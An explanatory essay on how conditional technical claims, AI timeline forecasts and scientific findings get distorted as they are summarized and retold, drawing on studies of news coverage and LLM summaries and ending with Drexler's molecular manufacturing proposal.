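# How technical claims about AI and future technology are distorted in debate

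## What turns a true technical claim into a false one?

Claims about what a technology can do, or when it will arrive, usually come with qualifiers. Without the stated condition, range, population or degree of certainty, the claim is no longer true. Most people meet a claim in a headline, a summary or somebody else's argument rather than in the original paper or forecast, and these shorter versions leave things out. Often the omission is harmless, but sometimes it makes a true claim false. Some people then believe the false version, and others dismiss the original work because of it. There are many examples in debates about artificial intelligence (AI), because forecasts and theoretical results in that field tend to be conditional, while readers mostly want to know what will happen.

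In his essay *When Ideas Round to False*, Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his early work on nanotechnology, calls a true idea "rounded to false" when someone shortens it by dropping the conditions that made it true. People round a complicated idea to a simpler one much as they round 2.4 to 2.

### What the short version leaves out

Drexler's essay says that conditions, mechanism and structure drop out of technical claims. His example of a lost condition is the economic case for markets. Markets process scattered information and allocate resources efficiently when there is competition, prices are transparent and there are no externalities, which are costs that fall on people outside the deal, such as a factory's smoke. The slogan "markets optimize resource allocation" leaves out these conditions. Someone who holds the full claim expects markets to handle pollution badly, because it explicitly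 excludes externalities, but someone who knows only the slogan has no reason to expect this.

Evolution is his example of a claim that becomes false when its mechanism is left out. Darwin described differential reproduction, in which organisms whose traits help them reproduce leave more descendants, so those traits become more common. The process has no goal. Saying "evolution improves organisms" replaces the process with a purpose, which makes a cave fish that has lost its eyes look like a mistake.

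A proposal gets distorted when it has several parts that work only together and people remember just one of them. Suppose engineers want to protect a town with levees, a spillway to relieve them, and an evacuation order if the river passes a certain height. If people retell this plan as "build levees", critics can correctly say that levees alone would fail in the first great flood, but their objection doesn't apply to the full plan.

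*From Writing Advice to Manuscript Governance* (2026), a paper on revising academic prose, argues that short qualifiers such as "may", "suggests" or "is associated with" can define a claim rather than just decorate it. Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues (2026), in *Generics in science communication*, studied how people read sentences without such qualifiers. A generic is a present-tense statement about a whole category with no "some" or "most" in it, such as "statins reduce the risk of major adverse cardiovascular events". The researchers wrote 18 conclusions from psychology and medicine in three versions: as a generic, in the past tense, and with a hedge. They showed these to 192 people with at most a bachelor's degree and 240 with higher degrees, most of them psychologists or biomedical researchers. Laypeople judged the generics to be more widely applicable and more credible than most scientists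 did, and two chatbots, ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek, rated them higher still. So the public can take a broader claim from a scientist's sentence than other scientists do, even when the wording is the same.

### What people then do with it

In one of the three failures Drexler distinguishes, people believe the false version, which carries the credibility of the original. In another, they see that the false version is false and reject the true idea along with it.

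The remaining failure occurs when a whole society makes that same rejection. The false version becomes the one everybody knows. Scientists, reviewers and journalists, whom Drexler calls gatekeepers, refute it repeatedly, often as crudely as its believers state it. Eventually hardly anyone can raise the true idea without seeming to defend the false one. This is hard to correct because the gatekeepers are right that the version they are refuting is false.

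Drexler believes this happened to his own proposal for molecular manufacturing, which gives him experience of the problem and a stake in the diagnosis. In his essay, he argues from examples he chose, and he doesn't count how often good ideas fail this way compared with how often critics reject ideas because they are bad.

### When a simplification does no harm

Being strictly false can't be the only thing wrong with the short version, because Newtonian mechanics is strictly false too, and Drexler himself calls it worth studying and using. For a spacecraft moving at 10 kilometres per second, Newton's formula for momentum is off by less than one part in a billion. At half the speed of light, the true value is 15% higher than Newton's. The science writer Isaac Asimov (1989) made the general point with the shape of the Earth. He argued that people who thought it was flat and people who thought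 it was a sphere were both wrong, but that anyone who thinks the two errors are equal is more wrong than either.

Some philosophers go further and hold that a falsehood can be better than the full truth. In *Models as Felicitous Falsehoods*, Elgin (2022) describes a model of dripping water that ignores gravity. Gravity is present but makes no difference at the point where the drop breaks off, and leaving it out lets physicists see why quite different liquids take the same shape there. She also draws on the philosopher Michael Strevens's criterion that an inaccuracy is harmless if it makes no difference to what one is trying to explain. Gas molecules are not perfect spheres, but their real shapes do not affect how a gas's pressure changes with its volume. Whether a model is adequate therefore depends on the inquiry. A review of Elgin's earlier book, *True Enough*, in Notre Dame Philosophical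 Reviews gives the example of astronomers treating planets as points when they calculate orbits, a simplification that would not work for planning a landing.

Le Bihan (2019) objects that an inaccurate model ultimately owes its value to the part that is accurate. The dispute is about what counts as scientific understanding, but on either view we have to ask what the missing part would have changed. For claims in public debate, a workable test is therefore whether someone who acts on the short version would act wrongly.

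For this test, "acts" has to include dismissing an idea, or the test would miss every case in which people reject something true because they have met only a caricature of it. The answer also depends on who is acting. Drexler counts "antibiotics cure infections and save lives" as rounded to false because it omits that the drugs work on bacteria, in short courses, where the benefits outweigh side effects and resistance. Acting on the slogan helps a patient with bacterial pneumonia but not one with a cold. It is much easier to say who the slogan would mislead than whether it is literally false, because "infections" could mean some, many or all infections.

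His opioid example fails the test more plainly. In 1980 a medical journal printed a letter about 11,882 patients who had received at least one opioid. Only four of them, about one in 3,000, developed a well-documented addiction. *Looking Back, Moving Forward in Pain Medicine*, a 2023 review, records that these patients were hospitalized. The claim that spread was that patients who take opioids for real pain do not get addicted. A doctor who acts on that claim prescribes the drugs for months to people at home with chronic pain, about whom the letter gave no evidence. *The opioid epidemic*, a 2017 review, reports that later letters and articles strengthened the same belief, including a study of 38 long-term patients that found misuse in only two, or about 5%. Misuse is a broader category than addiction, but that is still more than a hundred times the rate in the letter, which suggests how much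 it mattered that the letter's patients were in hospital.

### A lost condition in numbers

With forecasts, one can calculate the damage. Suppose an analyst studies a new type of reactor. If the government pays for a prototype, she thinks the reactor 90% likely to be in commercial use within ten years. If the government does not pay, she puts it at 5%. She thinks the funding itself 20% likely. Her overall probability is then

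0.20 × 0.90 + 0.80 × 0.05 = 0.18 + 0.04 = 0.22.

So she thinks the reactor will probably not be built. But the memorable part of her report is "90% likely if funded", and once somebody leaves out "if funded", the summary becomes "it will happen".

When a speaker says "it will happen," meaning only that they expect it to, a listener can take it as a guarantee. *Impact of uncertainty and ambiguous outcome phrasing on moral decision-making* cites work by Teigen and Filkuková suggesting that many people use "will" in this way.

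Whether someone who acts on "it will happen" makes a mistake depends on what they do. If the chance is really 22%, a power company would be wrong to cancel its other plants, but not to send two engineers on a course about the new reactor, since a 22% chance justifies that too.

The most likely result after ten years, at 78%, is that there is no reactor. People who remember the summary then conclude that the analyst was wrong, and she loses her reputation over a claim she did not make. In 97% of the cases without a reactor (0.76 out of 0.78), the government never paid for the prototype, so her 90% estimate was never tested.

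Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014), in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, treat conditional statements as predictions, though narrower ones. One of their examples is the economist Robin Hanson's claim that mass unemployment will follow if an AI as capable as a person is built and is cheap and easy to copy. They advise readers to identify a forecaster's unstated assumptions, and they acknowledge that spelling these out makes a forecast less informative, because it no longer covers futures in which the assumptions fail. But it also makes the forecast more likely to be true. People who shorten a forecast by dropping its assumptions make it broader and less likely to be true, usually without noticing.

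### Mode, median and scenario

Dates cause a different confusion, because a forecast of when something will happen spreads probability over many years, but people tend to quote only one.

| Period | Chance that it happens in this period | Chance that it has happened by the end |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2027 | 5% | 5% |
| 2027 | 20% | 25% |
| 2028 | 15% | 40% |
| 2029 | 12% | 52% |
| After 2029, thinly spread | 48% | |

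The forecast's mode, the single most likely year, is 2027. Its median, the date with half the probability on either side, falls late in 2029. Either is a fair answer to "when do you expect it?" They are more than a year apart because the forecast is lopsided, since the event can't happen before now but could happen much later. The forecaster gives 2027 itself only a 20% chance, and thinks there is a 75% chance that the milestone will not have been reached by the end of that year.

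Suppose a reporter cites the mode of a forecast, 2027, this year and its median, 2029, next year. The reporter will say that the forecaster has pushed the date back two years, when she has changed nothing. Newspapers compared an old mode with new medians when covering AI 2027, a scenario published in April 2025, as the AI Futures Project complained in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*.

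Always quoting the median would fix that error but leave a larger one, because a single year doesn't convey how wide the forecast is. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines* (2026), the philosopher Toby Ord gives 2038 as his median for AI that transforms the world, but the range he considers 80% likely to contain the date runs from three years away to a hundred. Ord thinks almost anyone who hears "four years" will take it to mean something like three to five, and that most people will feel entitled to complain if nothing has happened by the year named.

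A scenario describes one possible course of events in detail, and its writers need not think it more likely than not. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change's glossary, *Definition of Terms Used Within the DDC Pages*, describes scenarios as "neither predictions nor forecasts", and the panel's *Fourth Assessment Report* (2007) calls them alternative images "without ascribed likelihoods". (Armstrong and his co-authors use the word differently, for conditional forecasts like Hanson's.) Detail makes a scenario useful to planners, who can check a plan against it step by step, but it also makes the scenario improbable. If a story has ten steps, and each is 90% likely given the ones before it, the chance that all ten happen as told is about 35%. A reader who finds every step convincing may well believe the whole story.

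### Possible, likely, likely by a date, desirable

*Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (Wiblin, 2026) lists the fourteen mistakes Ord most often sees in discussions of AI timelines. One is forecasting what "could" happen instead of what "will" happen. These are different claims, and two others are closely related to them.

Saying that a technology is possible is a feasibility claim, which means that physics and engineering allow it, not that anyone will build it. Saying that it is likely requires knowing something about money, politics and what people want. Saying that it is likely by a certain date also requires a view of how fast the work will go. In the invented forecast above, the milestone is likely by the end of 2029 but unlikely by the end of 2027, so the sentence "she thinks it likely" is no use to someone planning for a particular date. Saying that the technology is desirable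 is a value judgement, which the other three claims cannot settle.

Futures researchers have long kept such claims apart. Voros (2017), in *The Futures Cone, use and history*, traces the distinction between classes of future back to the 1970s. Possible futures "might" happen, given knowledge that nobody has yet; his example is warp drive. Plausible ones "could" happen on present understanding, which is closer to what engineers mean by feasible. Probable ones are "likely to" happen, and preferable ones "should". Every probable future is also plausible, and every plausible one is possible, but a preferable future can fall anywhere, including among those that most people think ridiculous. Voros adds that these judgements are made at a particular time and can change. The first Moon landing was once thought preposterous and passed through most of the classes before it happened.

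Treating one class of claim as another can spoil a good argument. Armstrong and colleagues examined an influential paper by Steve Omohundro on the drives that advanced AI systems would develop, and found it much better as a warning of what could happen than as a statement of what must happen. People's judgements about whether a technology is desirable can also change how likely they are to use it. In the Wiblin interview, Ord gives the examples of human cloning and eugenic enhancement, which he thinks intellectuals a century ago would have expected to become common once the techniques existed. He says people gained the ability but mostly did not use it, because they had come to think it wrong.

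When an engineer argues that a machine is feasible, critics may reply that nobody will pay for it, that it is decades away, or that it would be dangerous. Even if all these objections are true, the machine may still be feasible.

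## How much do claims change as they are passed on, and why?

To measure how a claim changes, researchers need a fixed original to compare the retellings with. Science news stories can be traced to a published paper, so most measurements concern findings in medicine, psychology and biology, with some in computer science. Forecasts and engineering proposals may change more or less than these findings do.

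### From the paper to the news story and the tweet

*Understanding Fine-grained Distortions in Reports of Scientific Findings* (Wührl, Wright and colleagues, 2024) paired about 800 findings from scientific papers with sentences from news stories or tweets that reported them. Annotators with at least an undergraduate degree in the field or a related one marked whether each sentence stated a cause, a correlation or neither, and rated how certain it sounded on a four-point scale. They also chose the more general sentence in each pair, and picked the most and least sensational of four sentences at a time.

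The causal relation changed in 54% of the pairs and the level of certainty changed in 60%, counting changes in either direction. The table shows the changes most likely to mislead and, for comparison, the share of findings that became narrower.

| Change from paper to report | Science news | Tweets |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger causal claim | 14% | 12% |
| More certain | 33% | 33% |
| More general | 43% | 67% |
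| Less general | 29% | 17% |
| More sensational | 40% | 51% |

Certainty changed in 60% of pairs and rose in 33%, so it must have fallen in about 27%, which makes the overall drift towards certainty slight. The drift towards generality is much clearer, especially on Twitter, where the tweet was broader than the paper four times as often as it was narrower. About 44% of computer science findings gained certainty, compared with 29% to 32% in biology, medicine and psychology.

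These rates are probably too high for science reporting as a whole, because the researchers left out pairs in which the report nearly copied the paper. Their annotators also agreed only weakly, averaging about 0.2 for causality, certainty and generality on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Because annotators often disagreed about, for example, how certain a sentence sounded, some of the apparent changes between paper and report come from that disagreement. Combining several people's labels, as the researchers did, reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. The direction of an overall change is more reliable than its size, because random disagreement should raise the labels about as often as it lowers them.

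*Measuring Sentence-Level and Aspect-Level (Un)certainty in Science Communications* (Pei and Jurgens, 2021) found that news stories expressed scientific findings with less certainty than the papers' abstracts did, after controlling for field, journal, sentence length and readability. Pei and Jurgens trained a language model on sentences that people had rated for certainty, then ran it on 6,586 findings matched between an abstract and a news story. Part of the difference arose because news stories more often gave numbers vaguely. Pei and Jurgens suggest that journalists replace exact figures with words like "roughly" to suit lay readers. But journalists tended to drop the scientists' own expressions of doubt, such as "we suspect".

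In *Modeling Information Change in Science Communication with Semantically Matched Paraphrases*, Wright, Pei and colleagues (2022) repeated the comparison with whole papers. They used software to match 1.1 million pairs of findings from 12,147 papers and 26,784 news stories. Journalists again toned down the abstracts, but they overstated findings from the limitations sections, where scientists discuss possible flaws in their work. General news outlets' accounts differed more from the papers than those in press releases and science magazines did. In a separate set of 182,000 tweets, organisations stayed closest to the papers, while verified users and those with many followers changed the findings more.

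### Exaggeration that starts at the university

*The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press* (Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues, 2014) examined where exaggeration enters health news. The researchers collected 462 press releases that 20 leading British universities issued in 2011, together with the papers behind them and 668 resulting news stories. They looked for advice to readers, causal claims based on correlations, and conclusions about humans based on animals, cells or simulations. They counted a release or story as exaggerated if it went further than the paper. Their seven-level scale for causal claims distinguished "might increase cancer risk" from "can increase cancer risk".

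| | Releases that exaggerated | News that exaggerated, if the release did | News that exaggerated, if the release did not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice | 40% | 58% | 17% |
| Cause from correlation | 33% | 81% | 18% |
| Humans from non-human studies | 36% | 86% | 10% |

So most of the exaggeration was already in the press releases that journalists received. Sumner and colleagues put most of the responsibility on the scientists, who usually help to draft and approve the releases. Exaggeration did not clearly increase news coverage. Newspapers picked up 57% of the releases with inflated causal claims and 50% of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

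The study is correlational, and some papers may tempt both press officers and journalists to exaggerate. A later trial of press-release wording tested for causation. Press officers may also have responded to the criticism. *Causal overstatements reduced in press releases following academic study of health news* reports that the share of releases with overstated causal claims fell from 28% in 2014, before the earlier study came out, to 13% in 2015. The samples were small enough that the drop could be an ordinary fluctuation.

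Journalists can also mislead by what they choose to report. Smith, Nevarez and Zhu (2020), in *Disseminating Research News in HCI*, interviewed 12 researchers who study how people use computers, and all of them recalled at least one report that they thought had miscommunicated their work. One researcher's press release listed several results, including a minor finding that children want their parents to ask before posting about them online. A blog led with that finding, reworded in its headline as kids wishing their parents would shut up on social media. The researcher found the headline funny and conceded that it was technically true.

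### Why the results conflict

Sumner and colleagues found exaggerated causal claims in 39% of news stories, while Wührl and colleagues found them in only 14% of news sentences. Much of this gap comes from what each team compared. Sumner's team counted only studies that had found a correlation, which a journalist can wrongly report as a cause. They also read the headline and opening sentences, where a story's boldest claims appear. Wührl's team included findings of every kind, many of which the paper had already stated as causal.

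The disagreement about certainty depends partly on which part of the paper a researcher compares with the news coverage. Scientists state their results most firmly in the abstract and most cautiously in the limitations section. A journalist who wrote every sentence with the same moderate confidence would tone down claims from the abstract and overstate those from the limitations section, even with no inclination towards hype. This would explain the pattern Wright and colleagues found, though they did not test this explanation.

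A certainty score can also miss changes in what is being claimed. One of the papers that Wührl and colleagues used had found that fathers' conversations about weight were correlated with dieting among their adolescent children. The news version was that talking to kids about their weight "could" lead to eating disorders. The word "could" makes this sound less certain than the original, so a certainty score would rate the journalist as cautious. But the journalist also replaced fathers with parents, adolescents with kids, and a correlation with a possible cause.

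Generality is therefore the more useful measure of lost qualifiers. A condition such as "in adults over 65" limits whom a claim covers, and a writer can drop it while adding a "may", which makes the claim broader but less certain. Pei and Jurgens included conditions among the six aspects of certainty they studied, but their annotators marked fewer than a tenth of them as uncertain. Most conditions are firm statements about where a result holds, so dropping one doesn't necessarily change how certain the sentence sounds.

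### Longer chains

Claims are often retold again after they appear in a news story. Horta Ribeiro, Gligorić and West (2019) simulated this repeated retelling in *Message Distortion in Information Cascades*. They began with 16 medical abstracts of about 2,000 characters. One online worker shortened an abstract to 1,000 characters, a second worker who saw only that summary cut it to 500, and others continued to 250, 125 and finally 64 characters, or about ten words. They ran eight such chains for each abstract. In a control group, workers cut the original abstract directly to each length. Both groups lost information because of the length limits, so any extra loss in the chains must have come from the repeated retelling.

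The conclusions were distorted most. A summary at the end of a chain was about 25 percentage points less likely to convey the paper's conclusion correctly than one of the same length made directly from the abstract. Less important details, such as facts about the participants, were preserved better. One abstract was about coffee and death rates among about 400,000 people. Coffee drinkers died more often, but the association reversed after the scientists allowed for smoking and other factors. In one chain, the first few summaries kept this finding in some form, but the last stated the opposite of the paper's conclusion.

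When the researchers looked only at chains that continued from the best summary at the previous step, most kinds of fact survived at least as well as in the control group. A clear 500-character text is easier to shorten than a technical abstract. The main conclusion, however, still survived less well. Workers who knew more about the subject lost fewer facts when they summarised the original, but their knowledge made no significant difference in the chains, where earlier workers may already have dropped facts they would have recognised as important.

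How fast should we expect qualifiers to disappear? Suppose that each person who repeats a claim keeps a given qualifier with probability 0.8. The chance that it survives five retellings is

0.8⁵ = 0.33.

If the claim has three qualifiers, and each survives or drops out independently of the others, the chance that all three are still there is

0.33³ = 0.035, or 3.5%.

With these numbers, the most common result, at 44%, is that exactly one of the three qualifiers survives. This loss may be harder to notice than the loss of all three, because a claim with one qualifier still looks careful. For all three to have a 90% chance of surviving, each person would have to keep each qualifier 99.3% of the time. Someone who summarises the original directly, and keeps each qualifier 80% of the time, would keep all three about half the time.

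The calculation is only a rough guide. Qualifiers often stand in the same sentence, and a careless writer may drop them all at once. If they always survived or vanished together, the chance of keeping all three would be 33% instead of 3.5%. The survival rate also changes from step to step. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues found that a fact became less likely to survive the next summary as the texts got shorter. Individual key phrases became more likely to survive, probably because those that had lasted several rounds were the ones everybody thought important.

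The calculation also assumes that a lost qualifier never returns. In practice, readers can restore it if they can find the original. *The 42 problem in AI-assisted research* (Spitale and Germani, 2026) argues that whether readers can recover what an AI summary omits matters more than how much it omits, and that AI literature tools should report how recoverable their omissions are.

### Summaries by AI

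Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, collected 4,900 summaries of scientific abstracts and articles from ten language models. They checked each summary for three kinds of broad statement: generic claims, such as "parental warmth is protective"; results stated in the present tense, which reach beyond the people in the study; and recommendations for action. They then compared the summaries with the originals.

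Of 100 medical abstracts, 20 contained a broad statement of this kind. When the researchers simply asked for a summary of each, the number was 31 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 41 for ChatGPT-4.5, 65 for ChatGPT-4o and 89 for LLaMA 3.3 70B. Summaries from the three Claude models did not differ significantly from the original abstracts on this measure. Telling the models not to introduce inaccuracies nearly doubled the odds of a broad statement. Setting the temperature, which controls how random a model's output is, to zero cut the odds by 76%.

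Peters and Chin-Yee also compared the models with experts who had summarized 100 medical articles for *NEJM Journal Watch*, a digest for doctors. The experts' summaries were not significantly broader than the articles. The models tested on the same articles had nearly five times the experts' odds of making a broad statement. But those experts were writing for other experts, and a university press office might have done no better than the models.

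Some of these changes are harmless because they would not lead a reader to act wrongly. One abstract reported that weight-loss surgery "was associated" with fewer obesity-related cancers, and DeepSeek wrote "is associated". That counts as an overgeneralisation, but few people would act differently because of it. LLaMA's summary of a diabetes trial contains a more serious change. The trial showed that dulaglutide, at either of two weekly doses, controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks. LLaMA called the drug an effective and safe treatment option for young people with type 2 diabetes, dropping both the doses and the period. The study's percentages include both kinds of change.

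Two hypotheses may explain why models broaden claims. Peters and colleagues, who found that chatbots rated generics as more credible than people did, suggest that models may overuse them because they rate them too highly. Peters and Chin-Yee point to training, in which human raters may reward answers that sound confident and widely useful.

All ten models are now old. *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett, 2026) is the closest thing to a retest on current models, though it studied a harder task. The researchers had seven AI systems write research reports from many sources, then extracted the main conclusions. For each conclusion, one software agent searched the cited documents for support and another searched for evidence that limited or contradicted it. An automated judge then scored the conclusion from 1 (no overstatement) to 5, and the researchers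 consider a score of 3 or more materially misleading.

Across four sets of questions, the share of conclusions that scored 3 or more ranged from 25% to 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol, from 45% to 54% for Claude Opus 5.5, and from 85% to 93% for Gemini Deep Research. Newer systems therefore still have the problem, and still differ widely. The Claude models did best in the earlier study and the GPT models do best here, but the tasks are too different to show that either company's models have improved or declined. One possible cause of overstatement is that systems cite pages they haven't opened. GPT-5.6 Luna, another of the systems, opened only 19% of the pages it cited.

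AI did better in other tests. In *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026), GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro answered 75 questions about cancer papers with no distortions or invented facts, though they left out information that experts had included. In *Enhancing the quality and trustworthiness of large language model-generated summaries*, a panel of humans and models rated AI summaries of cancer research as 89% faithful and human-written ones as 62%. That comparison favours the AI summaries, because they were scientific while the human ones were in plain language, and the two sets covered different papers. Still, both results suggest that a model can stick to a single document when the task requires it. Models seem more likely to overstate when they have to decide what the evidence shows overall.

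Researchers have also run telephone games with language models. Acerbi and Stubbersfield (2023) had ChatGPT retell stories from earlier experiments on people, and found that it favoured much the same content as people do, including threats, bad news and details that fit gender stereotypes. Mohamed and colleagues (2025), in *LLM as a Broken Telephone*, had models translate texts back and forth between languages. Errors accumulated along the chain, and more restrictive instructions reduced them. Neither team counted qualifiers, so their experiments don't give an equivalent of the 0.8 for language models.

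### Memory and attention

The oldest explanation is that people rebuild a story from memory to fit what they already expect. In *Remembering* (1932), the psychologist Frederic Bartlett described having people read a text, write it down later from memory, and pass their version to the next person. His best-known text was a Native American story, "The War of the Ghosts", which became shorter and more conventional as English readers passed it on. They dropped its supernatural parts or explained them away. Bartlett mostly presented example chains, with few statistics.

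Gordon Allport and Leo Postman measured this loss in experiments described in *The Psychology of Rumor* (1947). One person described a picture to another who could not see it, who told a third, and so on. About 70% of the details were lost after five or six retellings, most of them early in the chain. This is close to the assumption above, since a survival rate of 0.8 removes 67% of details after five retellings and 74% after six. According to Allport and Postman, people dropped details, gave more weight to the few that remained, and changed these to fit their own expectations. A qualifier can be lost or distorted in these ways, particularly if it makes a story less striking or contradicts what the listener already thinks.

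But poor memory can't be the whole explanation, because the workers in Horta Ribeiro's study had the text in front of them while they wrote and still left out the conclusions.

Raymond Arnold's essay "You Get About Five Words" (2019) concerns attention instead. You can spend hours on a complicated idea with one colleague. With a few dozen people, you might rely on a long document that most of them read. If thousands of people have to act on the same idea, Arnold argues, you can count on them to share only about five words of it. "Markets optimize resource allocation" already uses four, which leaves no room for competition, transparent prices and externalities. Arnold says he made the numbers up, and his evidence is his experience of communities trying to coordinate. In Horta Ribeiro's experiment, even the control group, who worked straight from the abstract, lost facts as the length limit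 tightened, which gives some support to Arnold's general point but not to the number five.

### Citation and distance

Experts writing for other experts shorten claims too. In *Science in Action* (1987), the sociologist Bruno Latour described how a statement in a scientific paper changes as later papers cite it. A first paper might report that, in one laboratory's rats, a hormone appeared to raise blood pressure. A second cites it as showing that the hormone raises blood pressure. A third begins "Since the hormone raises blood pressure" and goes on to something else, and eventually nobody cites the first paper. Each step removes some of the words that tied the claim to particular people, methods and doubts.

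Latour based this on close readings of scientific papers and on nearly two years observing a laboratory in California. He was describing how science normally builds on earlier work, and scientists often drop hedges because better evidence has come in. Later authors dropped the hedges from the letter about opioid patients without better evidence, citing a count of hospital patients to support a belief about pain patients in general. Latour's method can show how this happens, but it can't measure how often.

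In *Inventing Accuracy* (1990), a study of nuclear missile guidance, the sociologist Donald MacKenzie argued that doubt about a technology first falls and then rises with distance from the work. The engineers who build and test a system know its weaknesses. People who are committed to the technology but don't do the work themselves, such as programme managers and users, doubt it least. Opponents of the technology and supporters of rival systems, who are further away still, doubt it most. MacKenzie called the dip in the middle the certainty trough. If he is right, this affects how claims are passed on, because the people who explain a technology to everyone else are often those who doubt it least.

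MacKenzie's own evidence is qualitative, and other studies offer only thin support. Pei and Jurgens found, in 265,758 findings from abstracts, that papers with more authors used more certain language. They cite MacKenzie for one possible reason, that a large team includes more people who were far from the experiment, but note that large teams may simply produce more certain results. In a survey by Peters and colleagues, laypeople read generics as broader and more credible than scientists did, which fits the part of MacKenzie's curve where doubt falls with distance. The survey is little evidence that doubt rises again further out, because MacKenzie's distant doubters have a reason to be hostile and most laypeople don't.

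There is also evidence against MacKenzie's claim that the people closest to the work are full of doubt about it. The anthropologist Myanna Lahsen (2005) studied climate modellers and found that some had become so attached to their models that scientists working with weather observations saw the flaws more readily. People who build something learn its weaknesses, but they also have a reason to overlook them.

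### How refutation hardens people

Scott Alexander's essay "The Cowpox of Doubt" (2014) offers one reason why people keep rejecting a true idea after someone has stated it properly. Cowpox is a mild disease that protects people against smallpox. Alexander argues that constantly refuting very weak beliefs, such as homeopathy or the claim that the Moon landings were faked, protects people against doubt in a similar way. They come to think that errors are easy to spot and that only fools make them, so they are badly prepared for questions where the evidence is hard to judge.

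Experiments support the underlying effect. In the early 1960s, the psychologist William McGuire and his colleagues studied beliefs that almost nobody questions, such as the value of brushing one's teeth. Some participants first read weak arguments against a belief, along with refutations. When they later faced a stronger attack, they held on to the belief better than people who had read nothing beforehand or only arguments in its favour.

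An engineer who has repeatedly refuted a crude version of a proposal may resist a careful version because it sounds like the crude one. McGuire's experiments make that plausible, but they tested ordinary people on uncontroversial beliefs over short periods, not specialists judging technical work. The engineer's resistance could also come from reasonable expectations. If nine out of ten proposals that use a certain phrase have turned out to be nonsense, a reviewer with little time is right to expect the same of the tenth. That expectation is a reason to read the tenth proposal later, or less hopefully, but the reviewer can't use it to determine whether the conditions in the proposal hold.

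## What was proposed as molecular manufacturing, and what was rejected?

Drexler believes that scientists rejected a caricature of molecular manufacturing, in which tiny robots stack atoms, and that the caricature's bad reputation kept his actual design from getting a fair hearing. To check this, we have to compare what he proposed, in both his technical and popular writing, with what his critics attacked.

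### How the machines would work

Drexler set out the design in *Nanosystems* (1992), a technical book based on his doctoral thesis. Chemists usually mix molecules in a liquid or gas, where they collide at random and may react in the wrong place. Drexler proposed fixing each reactive molecule to a moving part of a machine, which would carry it to the spot where it should react and keep it from touching anything else on the way. He calls this mechanosynthesis.

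An advocate's article, MIT Technology Review's *It's a Small, Small, Small, Small World* (1997), explains how such machines might build diamond. A diamond surface normally has a layer of hydrogen atoms that keeps it from reacting. A tool that binds hydrogen very strongly would pull off one of these atoms and then its neighbour. Another tool would bring a pair of carbon atoms to the two exposed spots. The pair would bond to the surface and break away from the tool because this releases energy, far more than random heat motion could supply to reverse the step. The process would take place in a vacuum or an inert gas, since stray molecules would react with the exposed spots.

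Heat keeps every part of such a machine jiggling, so the designer has to keep the jiggling small. If the tip of an arm behaves like a spring, it typically strays from its intended position by

σ = √(k_B T / k),

where k is the stiffness of the spring, T is the temperature and k_B is Boltzmann's constant. At room temperature, a tip with a stiffness of 10 newtons per metre strays by about 0.02 nanometres (a nanometre is a billionth of a metre). A tip a hundred times less stiff strays by 0.2 nanometres, which is more than the distance between neighbouring carbon atoms in diamond. This is why Drexler wanted stiff, diamond-like parts. In *When Ideas Round to False*, he complains that people changed "constraining molecular motions" to "precisely controlling" them, and then pointed out that heat makes precise control impossible.

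The machines would also have to make very few mistakes. If each step goes wrong with probability p, the chance that N steps all go right is (1 − p)^N. The table applies this formula to the error rates MIT Technology Review gives for existing processes.

| Process | Error rate per step | Chance of 1,000 steps without an error | Chance of a million steps without an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very good chemical synthesis | 1 in 100 | 0.004% | Practically zero |
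| Ribosome building a protein | 1 in 10,000 | 90% | Practically zero |
| Cell copying its DNA | 1 in a billion | 99.9999% | 99.9% |

A ribosome, the part of a cell that builds proteins, is accurate enough to build a chain of a few hundred amino acids, but it would be far too inaccurate to build a robot arm of several million atoms unless something corrected its errors.

Drexler also made ambitious claims about speed. In a list that Slashdot reprinted from the book, he says it appears possible for each device to perform more than a million operations a second, and for a system to assemble a one-kilogram object in under 10,000 seconds (less than three hours). A kilogram of carbon contains about 5 × 10²⁵ atoms. If each operation added one atom, at a million operations a second, finishing in 10,000 seconds would take about five million billion devices working at once. Nobody could make that many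 individually, so the proposal depends on machines that can make more machines.

### How far enzymes support it

An enzyme holds a molecule in a pocket whose shape and electric charges favour a particular reaction. Drexler's machines would also hold molecules in place and surround them with helpful chemical groups. But enzymes are flexible, mostly work in water, and depend on the right molecule drifting in, whereas Drexler's factory would have stiff parts, no water, and conveyors to deliver the molecules. The molecules would also be much more reactive, so the machine would have to prevent unwanted reactions by controlling their positions.

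Enzymes show that molecular machines can guide reactions and make products with every atom in place, but not that stiff machines can do so in a vacuum. The physicist Richard Jones makes this point in an interview reproduced in the Foresight Institute's *What kind of nanomachines will advanced nanotechnology use*. He says that biologists have learned a great deal since 1992 about how the cell's machines work, and that these machines don't work like scaled-down ordinary machinery.

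### How "atom by atom" turned into fingers

In his essay, Drexler says the popular press turned building atomically precise structures into "building atom by atom", and then into robots with fingers that grab atoms and stack them like Lego. But he used the phrase himself before most of the press coverage and before *Nanosystems*, so the dates don't quite fit his account.

The Foresight Institute's *Feasibility of Molecular Manufacturing* traces the proposal to 1981, when Drexler suggested mechanically positioning molecular objects so that they react at chosen sites. In 1986 he published a popular book, *Engines of Creation*, about a technology that "will handle individual atoms and molecules". Its central device was the assembler, which could bond atoms in almost any stable pattern. In his description, reproduced in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004), an assembler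 looks like a box with "a stubby robot arm" that moves pieces into place "Atom by atom (or group by group)".

In the same passage, the arm has interchangeable molecular tools at its tip, and chemical reactions bond each piece on contact. These details make the device more plausible, but they are easy to leave out. Even the MIT Technology Review article, which explained the tools carefully, compared atoms to Lego blocks. In a 1997 Los Angeles Times interview, *Scientists Pursue an Atomic Bricklayer*, the machine has become "a little robot that picks up atoms", and the scientist objects that its fingers would be too fat and too sticky.

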